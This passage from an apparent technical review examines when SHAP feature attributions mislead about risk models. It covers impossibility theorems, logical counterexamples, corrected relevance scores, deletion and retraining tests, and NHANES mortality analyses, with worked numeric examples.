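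The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including interventional SHAP. "Linear" here means that when a model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

Two further assumptions are that some background cases lie outside the short interval around the patient's value, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks built from the common ReLU units easily meet the second condition because they compute piecewise linear functions.

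For the proof, take a model that uses only one input. The other inputs get zero, so completeness leaves the one input with

φ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

which is the patient's prediction minus the average. Now choose any behaviour inside the interval. That settles f(x) but not the average, because some background cases lie outside. Let the function leave the edge of the interval in a straight line. Changing the slope of the line moves the average up or down as far as necessary, so some slope makes φ equal to any chosen number. Every local behaviour can therefore occur with every attribution.

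The proof uses two models, one that fits the null hypothesis and one that fits the alternative, both with attributions of zero for every input. The user sees the same chart in both cases, and so rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, h(0). Specificity is then at most 1 − h(0) and sensitivity at most h(0), so their sum is at most 1.

Unsurprisingly, different models can share a chart. The new result is that some of them will differ in whatever behaviour the user asks about. For small enough changes to the patient's values, a simpler method can do better. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at those values, correctly shows the response because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves far from them. But it doesn't help with a decision tree, whose output is flat except at its thresholds.

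### Wrong signs on average

The theorem is about worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages for a very simple family of curves:

f(x) = axⁿ − x

Here n is a fixed whole number of at least 2, a is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the case to explain has x = 1. Taking a positive SHAP value to mean that raising x would raise the output is wrong for at least a quarter of these models.

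Suppose a model's output is f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n = 2 and a = 1, and the background values of x have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.8. The output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.8, so the SHAP value is −0.8. The negative sign could suggest that raising x lowers the output, but the slope at x = 1 is +1, so a small increase in x raises it. The same mismatch occurs for every a between 0.5 and 5. More generally, if the mean of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the mismatch occurs for at least all values of a between 0.5 and 2. A value drawn from a standard normal distribution falls in that range about 28.6% of the time.

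The proof assumes that the mean of x in the background is 0, a condition missing from the formal statement. If n = 2 and every background case had x = 0.9, the sign would mislead for fewer than 1% of the models. The figure of a quarter therefore applies to this family of models with a background where x has mean 0, and is not a general error rate for SHAP.

### The same failure in a small tree

The theorem as proved does not cover tree ensembles, because it assumes that the models can form sloping lines, and a tree's output is constant between thresholds. The idea of the proof still applies to trees. The proof only requires shifting the average without changing the output near the patient, which can be done by changing a distant leaf.

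Suppose a model has one input, spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a patient has a value of 5. The table gives the predicted risk in four possible models.

| Model | Below 4 | 4 up to 5 | 5 up to 6 | 6 and above | Average | SHAP value at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Dip | 32.5% | 10% | 30% | 32.5% | 30% | 0 |
| Bump | 27.5% | 50% | 30% | 27.5% | 30% | 0 |
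| Rising | 10% | 10% | 30% | 55% | 30% | 0 |

The patient's prediction, the average and the SHAP value are identical in all four models. If the input fell from 5 to 4.9, the risk would stay at 30% in the flat model, drop to 10% in the dip and rising models, and jump to 50% in the bump model. A user who sees only the chart must reject "flat" with the same probability for all four, so specificity and sensitivity again add up to no more than 1. Changing the value function doesn't help either, because with a single input, interventional, conditional and path-dependent SHAP all give the prediction minus the average.

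These trees have at most two splits on any path, and the risk just below 5 could have been any percentage. If it is c%, a risk of (33.75 − c/8)% below 4 and from 6 upwards keeps the average at 30%. Requiring outputs to be probabilities does impose some limits that don't apply to the theorem's models. For example, if a patient has a predicted risk of 100% and a SHAP value of 0 in a one-input model, the model must predict 100% for practically everyone.

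Unlike the dip, the rising model does not look contrived, because its predicted risk goes up with the input, as a clinician would expect of many laboratory results. Yet the SHAP value is still zero for a patient whose predicted risk would fall by 20 points after a small change in the input. If we know that a model's predicted risk can only rise with an input, we know the direction of any response, but not its size or whether there is one.

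### An input that settles the output and gets zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began a separate line of criticism with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They work in a branch of computer science that explains predictions by logical proof, and ask whether SHAP values agree with what one can prove about an input. Their simplest counterexample, from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), is a tree with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where all four combinations are equally common.

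| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The average output is 0.75. If only x₁ is known, the expected output is 1, and if only x₂ is known, it is the mean of 1 and 3/2, or 1.25. The two orders of arrival give:

- x₁ first: the output rises from 0.75 to 1, so x₁ adds 0.25. Then x₂ adds nothing.
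- x₂ first: the output rises from 0.75 to 1.25, so x₂ adds 0.5. Then x₁ takes it down to 1 and adds −0.25.

The SHAP value of x₁ is therefore 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25, so the chart shows a bar only for x₂. This is the wrong input, because the output stays at 1 as long as x₁ is 1, whatever the value of x₂, and can change only if x₁ changes.

x₂ gets its 0.25 because SHAP credits inputs off the patient's path, which Campbell and colleagues had already objected to. A further problem is that the input that decides everything gets zero. Misleading values also occur with more than two inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a tree with four inputs in which the one that plays no part in the prediction has the largest SHAP value in absolute terms. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions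 with any number of inputs.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism from these models, which have abrupt jumps, to functions whose output changes only at a limited rate. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) work through such a function, with two inputs that each range from 0 to 2. When both inputs equal 1, the output is 1. Changing x₂ alone from that point has no effect, while raising x₁ to 2 lifts the output to 3. With evenly spread inputs, the SHAP values at that point are again 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

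### Relevance and the corrected scores

These criticisms depend on a precise definition of relevance. A set of inputs is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other inputs take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any input is removed, and an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such explanation. In the two-input tree, the only abductive explanation consists of x₁, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. Defining relevance by the minimal sets of inputs whose change could alter the output gives the same relevant inputs.

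The critics keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function. Instead of the expected output, they use

v(S) = 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the tree, v is 1 for {x₁} and for both inputs together, and 0 for {x₂} and the empty coalition, so the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In general, an input's score is the share of arrival orders in which it completes a sufficient set. Létoffé and colleagues prove that this score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant, a guarantee that no version of SHAP described so far provides.

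The corrected scores provide this guarantee but leave out a lot of other information. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show the direction of an effect or its size in percentage points. In the small model of lactate and blood pressure, any change to either finding changes the predicted risk. Both inputs are therefore needed to guarantee the output, and each scores ½ for every patient.

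The scores become more useful if "the same output" means the same decision. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when the risk reaches 12%. Patients with high lactate have a risk of 15% or 40%, and the others have 5% or 10%, so lactate alone determines whether the alarm goes off. Lactate scores 1 and blood pressure scores 0. These scores correctly explain the alarm, but a doctor who wanted to know how ill the patient was would miss that, when lactate is high, low blood pressure raises the risk from 15% to 40%.

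For numerical outputs, the result also depends on how large a difference counts as a change. In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 and treat outputs exactly that far apart as the same. Their own example fails under that rule because, with x₂ fixed at 1, the output is either 1 or 3/2, so x₂ is sufficient by itself and counts as relevant. The example works with any smaller tolerance. The definition also considers every possible combination of values, so a combination that no patient has could make an input relevant.

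The critics have a good point about classifiers whose outputs are only labels. In another of their examples, the classes are numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the input that determines the class gets a SHAP value of 0, while two irrelevant inputs get 0.083 and −0.5. Renumbering the classes, which changes only their names, would change the SHAP values but not the corrected scores. The criticism is weaker for a risk model, where the difference between 10% and 40% is meaningful.

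Computing the corrected scores exactly can be much harder than computing SHAP values, and is NP-hard even for some classes of logical circuit on which exact SHAP values are quick to compute. The tool nuSHAP therefore estimates the scores from random orderings of the inputs and, for complex models, checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's five highest-ranked inputs with SHAP's, using a measure of agreement from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. Mean agreement was between 0.69 and 0.84 on two datasets with single decision trees, and between 0.05 and 0.43 on three with boosted trees. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which seems too strong for the single trees. Low agreement does not by itself show that either tool is wrong, because they measure different things.

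A repair that needs less computation keeps the standard SHAP software but applies it to a new function, which is 1 where the model's output matches its output for the patient and 0 elsewhere. On six small trees from the critics' earlier work, the standard software ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. However, those trees were already known counterexamples, and the modified version has no general guarantee.

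### Zeros that come from cancellation

Defenders of SHAP can give both lines of criticism the same answer they give Campbell and colleagues, that SHAP values divide up the difference between this case and the background. For the two-input tree, the comparisons with each background case are as follows.

| Background case (x₁, x₂) | Its output | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
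| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0 | +0.25 |

x₂ receives credit because it is part of the reason (0, 0) scores lower than the case being explained. Changing x₂ to 1 in (0, 0) would raise the output by 2. x₁ receives zero because two effects cancel. Having x₁ = 1 contributes positively in the comparison with (0, 0) and negatively, by the same amount, in the comparison with (0, 1).

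The same thing happens in the dip model. The patient's risk is 20 points higher than that of the 10% of people between 4 and 5, and 2.5 points lower than that of the 80% who are below 4 or at 6 or above. These differences average to exactly zero.

As before, this defence works for the question of division but not for reliance or response. It also protects only readers who know that a missing bar may hide large effects in opposite directions. Software could reveal these effects by showing the spread of an input's credit across the background cases as well as the mean. Interventional TreeSHAP already calculates the credit for each case before averaging.

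### How typical are the bad cases?

Another reply is that worst cases may be rare. The theorem allows any model in a rich class, while a real model is trained with a particular algorithm on data from real patients. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might give models structure that makes SHAP more reliable than their theory guarantees, although in their experiments with trained neural networks SHAP usually performed close to guessing. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* likewise leaves open how common the troublesome functions are. The constructed trees don't show how often such functions occur among clinical models.

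Some of these failures arise much more easily than others. An input that the model uses can get a bar near zero just because the patient's value gives an output near the average, as in the rising model. Among many patients, this is bound to happen to some. An input that completely determines the output can get zero only if its effects cancel almost exactly, which is presumably less common.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change which of two strongly correlated inputs it favours. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and free of ties. This separate theorem does cover gradient-boosted trees. The proposed remedy is to average over many models and accept ties between correlated inputs. The theorem does not address how a single model would respond to a change in its inputs.

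### Narrower questions that have answers

Even if SHAP values cannot answer every question about a model's behaviour, they might still rule out some possible models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formal criterion. Before seeing a SHAP chart, a user knows the prediction and the class of models that could have produced it. The chart eliminates some of these models. It counts as informative if the remaining models are less able, as a group, to fit random labels. This ability is a standard measure of the complexity of a class.

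By this criterion, interventional SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the overall average, a patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with that patient. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other cases using leaves too small to contain any of those points. The patient's SHAP values therefore don't restrict what the model might predict for other patients.

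The result also holds for sums of deep one-input trees, where SHAP correctly recovers each input's contribution for the patient. The criterion is so demanding that a chart can be right about one patient and still count as uninformative because it places no limit on predictions for others. Some users will reasonably want only a correct explanation for one patient. Günther and colleagues answer that a method for explaining single decisions is very hard to judge if each explanation stands alone, and that SHAP values already depend on the model's behaviour for other inputs.

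SHAP values are informative when the trees have a fixed maximum depth and the sample is large enough. But the proof uses only one fact that the values reveal, the average prediction, which a clinical chart already displays. The dip model also has a depth of only two, so a chart that is informative in this sense may still not answer the user's own question. The result is of little use for real ensembles, because the proof requires a sample of at least 2 to the power of the depth, and a single tree equivalent to 1,000 trees of depth 10 could have a depth of up to 10,000.

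SHAP values from many patients are a more reliable guide than one patient's to whether an input can safely be dropped from a model. In the dip model, the patient at 5 has a SHAP value of zero but someone at 4.5 has −20 points, while in the flat model everyone has zero. Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values over their patients and discard the inputs with the smallest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is not always safe. Its counterexample is a model with two inputs, for data that lie on a ring, in which one input has an interventional SHAP value of zero for every real case although the output clearly depends on it. This can happen because the calculation mixes values from different cases and so runs the model on points off the ring, where the outputs can cancel the input's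 effect on the ring.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this problem by shuffling each column of the data separately, which breaks the correlations between inputs, and calculating SHAP values for the shuffled cases. An input's SHAP value is zero in every case the shuffling could produce if and only if the model's output never depends on that input across those cases. They also prove that if an input's average SHAP value over the shuffled data is small, removing the input has little effect on the predictions. This holds for KernelSHAP, a popular method of estimating SHAP values, even when its estimates are inaccurate. The guarantee applies to the model as a whole, so a bar missing from one patient's SHAP chart is still not evidence that the input made no difference to that patient's prediction.

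For a single patient, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with changed inputs. They prove that testing random changes can show whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. This can take many runs. In their example, a user wants to know whether changes of 5% in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can change no faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms.

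Tree ensembles have no such limit on how fast their output can change, because it can jump, but they are easier to check one input at a time. If the other inputs are held fixed, the output can change only where the input crosses one of the model's thresholds for it. Running the model with one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, one below the lowest and one above the highest therefore gives the complete response to that input. For the dip model, this takes four runs.

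## Tests on models whose reliance on each input is known

Checking whether a SHAP chart is correct requires independent evidence of how the model uses its inputs. Researchers get this evidence in four ways: they change an input and observe the output, delete the inputs that SHAP ranks highest, retrain the model without those inputs, or build a known rule into the model or its training data. These tests measure different things, so the same SHAP values can pass one and fail another.

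### Changing one input

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained models behave better than the worst cases in their theorem by applying SHAP to neural networks for eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained the outputs for 20 test cases.

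Bilodeau and colleagues found the correct answers by running the networks. For each case and input, they made 20 copies that differed only in that input, with values spread evenly up to 10% of its range on either side. The first task was to say whether raising the input gave a higher output, on average, than lowering it. The imagined user answers yes if the attribution exceeds some threshold. The second task was to say whether the output was sensitive to the input, meaning that it varied more across the copies than it did for 80% of a comparison set. For this task, the user ignores the attribution's sign and considers only its size. Trying 40 thresholds shows how many correct detections each method gives for a given number of false alarms.

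They compared SHAP with four other methods. The simplest was the gradient, which SmoothGrad averages over many slightly altered copies of the test case. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs for such copies. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference case to the test case. Its attributions, like SHAP values, sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two cases.

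| Method | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to guessing in almost all experiments | Close to guessing |
| Integrated gradients | Close to guessing in most experiments; results depend on the reference case | Close to guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others | Close to guessing |

The image results are weaker evidence about SHAP than the table results. Computing SHAP for every pixel was impractical, so the software hid pixels in groups, whereas the test changed one pixel at a time.

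Some of the failure on the direction task comes from the rule for reading the chart. In a linear model with independent inputs, a SHAP value has the same sign as the input's weight when the input is above its average and the opposite sign when it is below. If half the cases are below average, a user who looks only at the sign will be right half the time, no better than guessing, while one who also checks whether the input is above or below average will always be right. This probably explains why integrated gradients did better with the minimum of the data as the reference case than with the average, since every value differs from the minimum in the same direction.

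The experiment is good evidence that the sign of a SHAP value alone is a poor guide to how the output would respond if the input changed. It doesn't show that a more careful reader would have done as badly on these networks.

Querying the model directly also took less computation than estimating SHAP values. The answer key took 20 model runs per input, or 200 for a case with ten inputs. The SHAP estimates for tables combined 500 sampled coalitions with 100 background cases, which can require 50,000 runs per case. TreeSHAP is much faster, so the difference in computation would be smaller for tree ensembles.

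Twenty runs can still miss a narrow dip between two test points, unless there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether raising one input by up to 5% could move the output by more than 1%. Three evenly spaced runs are enough, because if all three return the original output, it cannot have moved by more than about 0.8% anywhere between them. Changing many inputs together takes far more runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This explains the figure of about 20,000 for ten inputs.

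### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

A deletion test withholds inputs in rank order and records how quickly the prediction falls. An insertion test starts with all inputs withheld and restores them in the same order. The insertion score is the average output over the steps, and a higher score means the ranking put the inputs that raise the prediction first.

For the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, SHAP ranks lactate first. Restoring lactate brings the expected output to 27.5%, and then restoring blood pressure brings it to 40%, for a score of 33.75. The opposite order gives 25% and then 40%, for a score of 32.5, so SHAP's order is better here.

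With more inputs, SHAP often does not rank them in the best order. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, trained decision trees on nine public datasets and explained 200 cases for each. They compared Shapley values, and several related averages over coalitions, with a method that searches directly for a ranking that does well on both insertion and deletion. The direct search scored clearly higher on insertion and was competitive on deletion. SHAP scored lower on insertion because a SHAP value averages over all coalitions, while the insertion score depends only on the few that arise along one order. The treatment of withheld inputs does not explain the gap, since the SHAP values and the scores used the same path-dependent value function. A poor insertion score is therefore evidence that SHAP is worse at finding the few inputs that support a prediction, but not that it is worse at dividing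 the prediction among all of them.

The result also depends on the version of SHAP. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight value functions on five risk datasets, using gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression. No version came first on every measure. Versions that concentrated credit on a few inputs tended to do better on the insertion measure, while versions whose values stayed stable under small changes to the case tended to do better on deletion.

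Deletion tests can mislead because something has to replace the deleted value. Suppose a patient in shock has a blood pressure of 70/40, and the test replaces the second number with an average of 75. The result, 70/75, is impossible because blood pressure can't be higher between heartbeats than during them. The tree model will still return a prediction, but it was never trained on such a patient. A sharp fall in the prediction could mean that the model relies on the second number for real patients, or only that it behaves oddly for impossible ones. Interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations of original and replacement values, so a deletion test that fills in values the same way may not reveal this problem.

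### Retraining without them

Retraining the model after each removal avoids testing it on impossible patients, because the new model is trained without the removed input, but it also changes what the test measures. For example, the earlier model predicts a risk of 30% with finding L and 10% without it, which we will assume are the true risks. It ignores finding B, which agrees with L in 90% of patients. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

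| Input removed | AUC of the original model, with a constant filled in | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| L | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.656 | 0.656 |

The original model relies entirely on L, so without it, its predictions are no better than guesses. The retrained model uses B instead and recovers most of the lost accuracy. If B were an exact copy of L, removing L and retraining would not reduce accuracy. Retraining therefore shows how hard an input is to replace, which is only indirect evidence of how much the original model used it.

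The most thorough recent test of this kind on a tree ensemble comes from education. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly. The data, from an online tutoring platform, were a 2012 dataset of about 2.6 million answers and a 2009 dataset of about 241,000. The 13 inputs included the problem's difficulty, the student's past accuracy and the response time. The researchers ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and measured its AUC on students who were not in the training data. For comparison, they also removed the same number of inputs at random.

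| Inputs removed | 2012, top-ranked | 2012, random | 2009, top-ranked | 2009, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Removing SHAP's top inputs did more damage at every step, but two older rankings, split gain and permutation importance, did about as well. Split gain adds up how much an input's splits improved the fit during training. Permutation importance is the accuracy lost when an input's values are shuffled among the cases. On the 2012 data, removing the top five inputs lowered the AUC to 0.647 with SHAP's ranking and 0.668 with permutation importance. With seven removed, permutation importance did better, lowering the AUC to 0.586, compared with 0.632 for SHAP. Padi and colleagues conclude that any reasonable ranking beats chance on this test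 and that SHAP is not uniquely faithful.

The study also found that the path-dependent and interventional versions of TreeSHAP ranked the 13 inputs almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.989 and 0.996 on the two datasets (1 means the same order). The versions could have disagreed, because some inputs were strongly correlated. The sizes of the values did differ. On the 2012 data, past accuracy on the same skill averaged 0.322 in one version and 0.280 in the other. Filom and colleagues constructed an example in which the ranking reverses with the layout of the trees, but this was not a serious problem in this ensemble.

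The removal test also helped find a mistake in the data. In an early version, the input for a skill's difficulty accidentally revealed the correct answers during training. It received about 36% of the total SHAP importance, and the model's AUC on new students fell to about 0.63. The ranking failed the removal test until the researchers corrected the input. A similar leak in the original 2009 data had ranked recent accuracy first, and it dropped to fifth once they removed duplicate rows. The large SHAP values seem to have described those models correctly, since the models did use the leaked answers, but they would have misled anyone who took them as findings about how students learn.

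All of these results concern rankings averaged over many students. Padi and colleagues did not test whether the chart for any one student was faithful, and they call this the most important work still to do.

### Planting a known rule

Another way to get an answer key is to generate data from a chosen rule, train a model on the data and check whether SHAP recovers the rule. However, the model may have learned a different rule. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes such a test with 50 inputs in ten groups of five correlated inputs. The answer key divides each group's importance equally among its members. The paper acknowledges that a model may use just one of two correlated inputs, and that giving that input all the credit would then be legitimate.

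The same ambiguity affects a result from Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026). In *RoSHAP*, they trained XGBoost on 600 generated cases with 1,000 inputs, only ten of which carried any information about the outcome. The four highest SHAP scores went to informative inputs, but four other informative inputs, including the strongest of the ten, scored zero or close to it. Xiang and colleagues take this as a failure of a single SHAP analysis. Most likely, however, this model hardly used those inputs, which is quite possible with so few cases for so many inputs. If so, the SHAP values described the model correctly, and the model had missed part of the rule.

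Their alternative retrains the model on many resampled versions of the data and favours inputs whose SHAP scores are consistently large. With 1,000 rounds, it placed eight of the ten informative inputs in the top 12. This is a better way to search for informative inputs, for example when choosing which genes to study next, but it is less useful to a hospital that wants to know what its one installed model relies on.

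Researchers can know how much a model relies on each input if they build the model by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pair artificial datasets with neural networks whose weights they set to follow a known rule. In one type of network, some inputs cancel others. As a medical parallel, they describe a normal temperature, which would usually lower a patient's predicted risk but means little if the patient has just taken a drug for fever. The networks work like unit tests, which programmers use to check one function at a time, and Lee and colleagues used them to find a discrepancy in a popular attribution library. The networks are much simpler than a hospital's risk model, so an explanation method that passes these tests may still fail in practice.

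Even when the rule that generates the outcome is fully known, the correct score for each input depends on how importance is defined. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of an outcome equal to Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. A third input, Q, is not in the rule but is correlated with Z. If that correlation is 0.9, three reasonable definitions of importance give the following scores, as shares of the variance that the inputs can explain together.

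| Input | Used alone | Lost on retraining without it | Shapley average over all coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

None of the inputs predicts anything by itself. Prediction fails without W but gets only slightly worse without Z, because Q can replace Z. The Shapley average gives Q some credit because Q helps whenever W is known and Z is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that this credit correctly reflects Q's predictive information but does not show which inputs the rule contains. The scores in the table describe the population rather than one fitted model, which could rely on Q heavily or not at all.

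Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tests explanations separately against the rule planted in the data and the fitted model. The study trained random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks on data with planted interactions, then used Shapley-based scores to rank pairs of inputs for individual cases. Between 91% and 95% of the highest-ranked pairs truly interacted. This supports extending SHAP to interactions, which ordinary charts leave out.

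A SHAP value can hide a lot about how an input affects a prediction. Oh measures an input's effect both by adding its value to background cases and by removing it from the case in question. For lactate in the patient with both findings, these effects are 10 and 15 points, and with only two inputs the SHAP value is their mean, 12.5. The same mean could also come from an input that matters only in combination with others, or from one that others make unnecessary. Across eight real datasets, Oh found that 45% to 57% of pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values fell into different categories of this kind.

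### When SHAP ranks inputs correctly

A SHAP ranking is safest to interpret when the model adds up a separate effect for each input and the inputs are independent. The continuous definitions of importance that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compare then agree, so it doesn't matter which one the ranking reflects. Clinical data rarely meet these conditions, but a ranking can stay stable despite some correlation if the inputs differ clearly in importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a test with 50 XGBoost models trained on breast cancer data from different random seeds. Two measurements of tumour cells, the largest perimeter and the largest area, had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their SHAP order reversed in 48% of comparisons between models. Two other measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but very different importance, and their order reversed in only 2%.

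A ranking averaged over many cases is also safer than one for a single case. All of this assumes that nobody has tried to deceive the reader. Padi and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that someone can deliberately build a model whose SHAP values hide an input it relies on.

SHAP can still rank inputs correctly for an individual patient when the inputs interact. In the small model of lactate and blood pressure, changing the finding with the longer SHAP bar would move the predicted risk more than changing the other, for all four kinds of patient. The ranking fails when an input's effects cancel across the background cases, as they do in the two-input tree of Létoffé and colleagues.

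## Recalculating SHAP values for models of patient mortality

For most clinical models, nobody knows in advance what a correct SHAP chart would look like. Researchers can still recalculate the SHAP values in a different way for the same model and patients. Any change in the chart then comes from the method of calculation.

### A bar for an input the model never had

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, did this with the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines people across the United States. Using data from 25,535 participants from 1999 to 2014, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Its AUC was 0.772. The survey also included body mass index (BMI), but they left it out of the model.

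Interventional SHAP gave BMI no credit because the model did not use it, whereas conditional SHAP gave it some and shortened the bars for the other inputs. The credit conditional SHAP gives to an unused input can be large. In the earlier two-input model, finding B got 4 of the 10 points.

Chen and colleagues also calculated conditional values for the four real inputs without BMI. The bars differed from those in the five-input chart, although the model, the people and the value function were the same. A conditional SHAP chart therefore depends partly on which columns the analyst includes. Adding hip circumference, for example, would probably have divided the credit for body size among more inputs.

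### When each version is useful

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They call interventional SHAP "true to the model" because it credits only inputs the model uses, and conditional SHAP "true to the data" because it follows the correlations among the inputs. They illustrate each with an experiment.

The first example concerns people whom a lender's model marked as likely to default. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on public loan data and ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value. They then set the inputs to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The result had to come out this way, because in a logistic regression the interventional value is exactly how far the log-odds fall when the input is set to its average. It illustrates what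 interventional SHAP measures in such a model but is not independent evidence for the method.

In a second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did, so it would be more useful to a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment. It recovered more because a gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene that the lasso had kept.

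However, an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, gave about the same benefit with interventional SHAP. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

The two labels have caused some confusion, and Campbell and colleagues, for instance, swap them when summarising the paper. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, object that conditional values still explain a model's output, so they will not reveal a relationship between an input and the disease that the model has missed. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, propose leaving the model out when the question is about the data, and applying Shapley's formula to a measure of how strongly the inputs and the outcome depend on each other.

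### Sensitive attributes and their proxies

An auditor could, for example, use conditional SHAP to check whether a model that leaves out ethnicity still depends on it through postcode. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies. Neither method shows whether a correlation is unfair, since conditional SHAP would also credit an attribute that is correlated with a legitimate clinical input.

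Ter-Minassian and colleagues show that conditional SHAP can also make an unfair model look fairer. Their model chooses patients for treatment by sex alone, but men are more likely than women to be eligible for surgery. Suppose, for illustration, that half of patients are men, and that 90% of men and 10% of women are eligible. The model's output for an eligible man is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.3 to sex and 0.2 to eligibility, so two-fifths of the difference appears to reflect medical need. Interventional SHAP correctly attributes all 0.5 to sex.

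But a model can be unfair even when sex has an interventional value of zero. In another of their examples, the model selects patients who are both male and eligible, and every patient in the background data is male. Replacing a man's sex with that of a background patient never changes the output, so sex gets a value of zero, even though the model would reject every woman. An auditor can detect this by changing an eligible man's recorded sex to female and rerunning the model.

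### Mortality trends that depend on the method

Campbell and colleagues trained an XGBoost model of 100 trees on 500 people from NHANES I, the first round of the survey, in the early 1970s. The model used 27 inputs to predict death within ten years and was right for 83% of another 659 people. They then compared explanations of its predictions from path-dependent TreeSHAP and from Eject, their alternative that credits only inputs on the patient's path through each tree.

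TreeSHAP's and Eject's values differed greatly for the people whom the model predicted would die. For one group of six, TreeSHAP's values for age were about 50% larger than Eject's. Campbell and colleagues examined one person more closely and found that the two methods gave the largest value to different inputs. Of the inputs they plotted for this person, only blood pressure and eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) had similar values under both methods.

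They suspect that TreeSHAP gives strong predictors extra credit from branches the patient never reached. A strong predictor tends to push the output in the same direction wherever it appears in the trees, so this credit adds up, while for a weak predictor it tends to cancel out. In their simulations, TreeSHAP gave more credit than Eject to the most informative inputs and less to the least informative ones, which fits this explanation.

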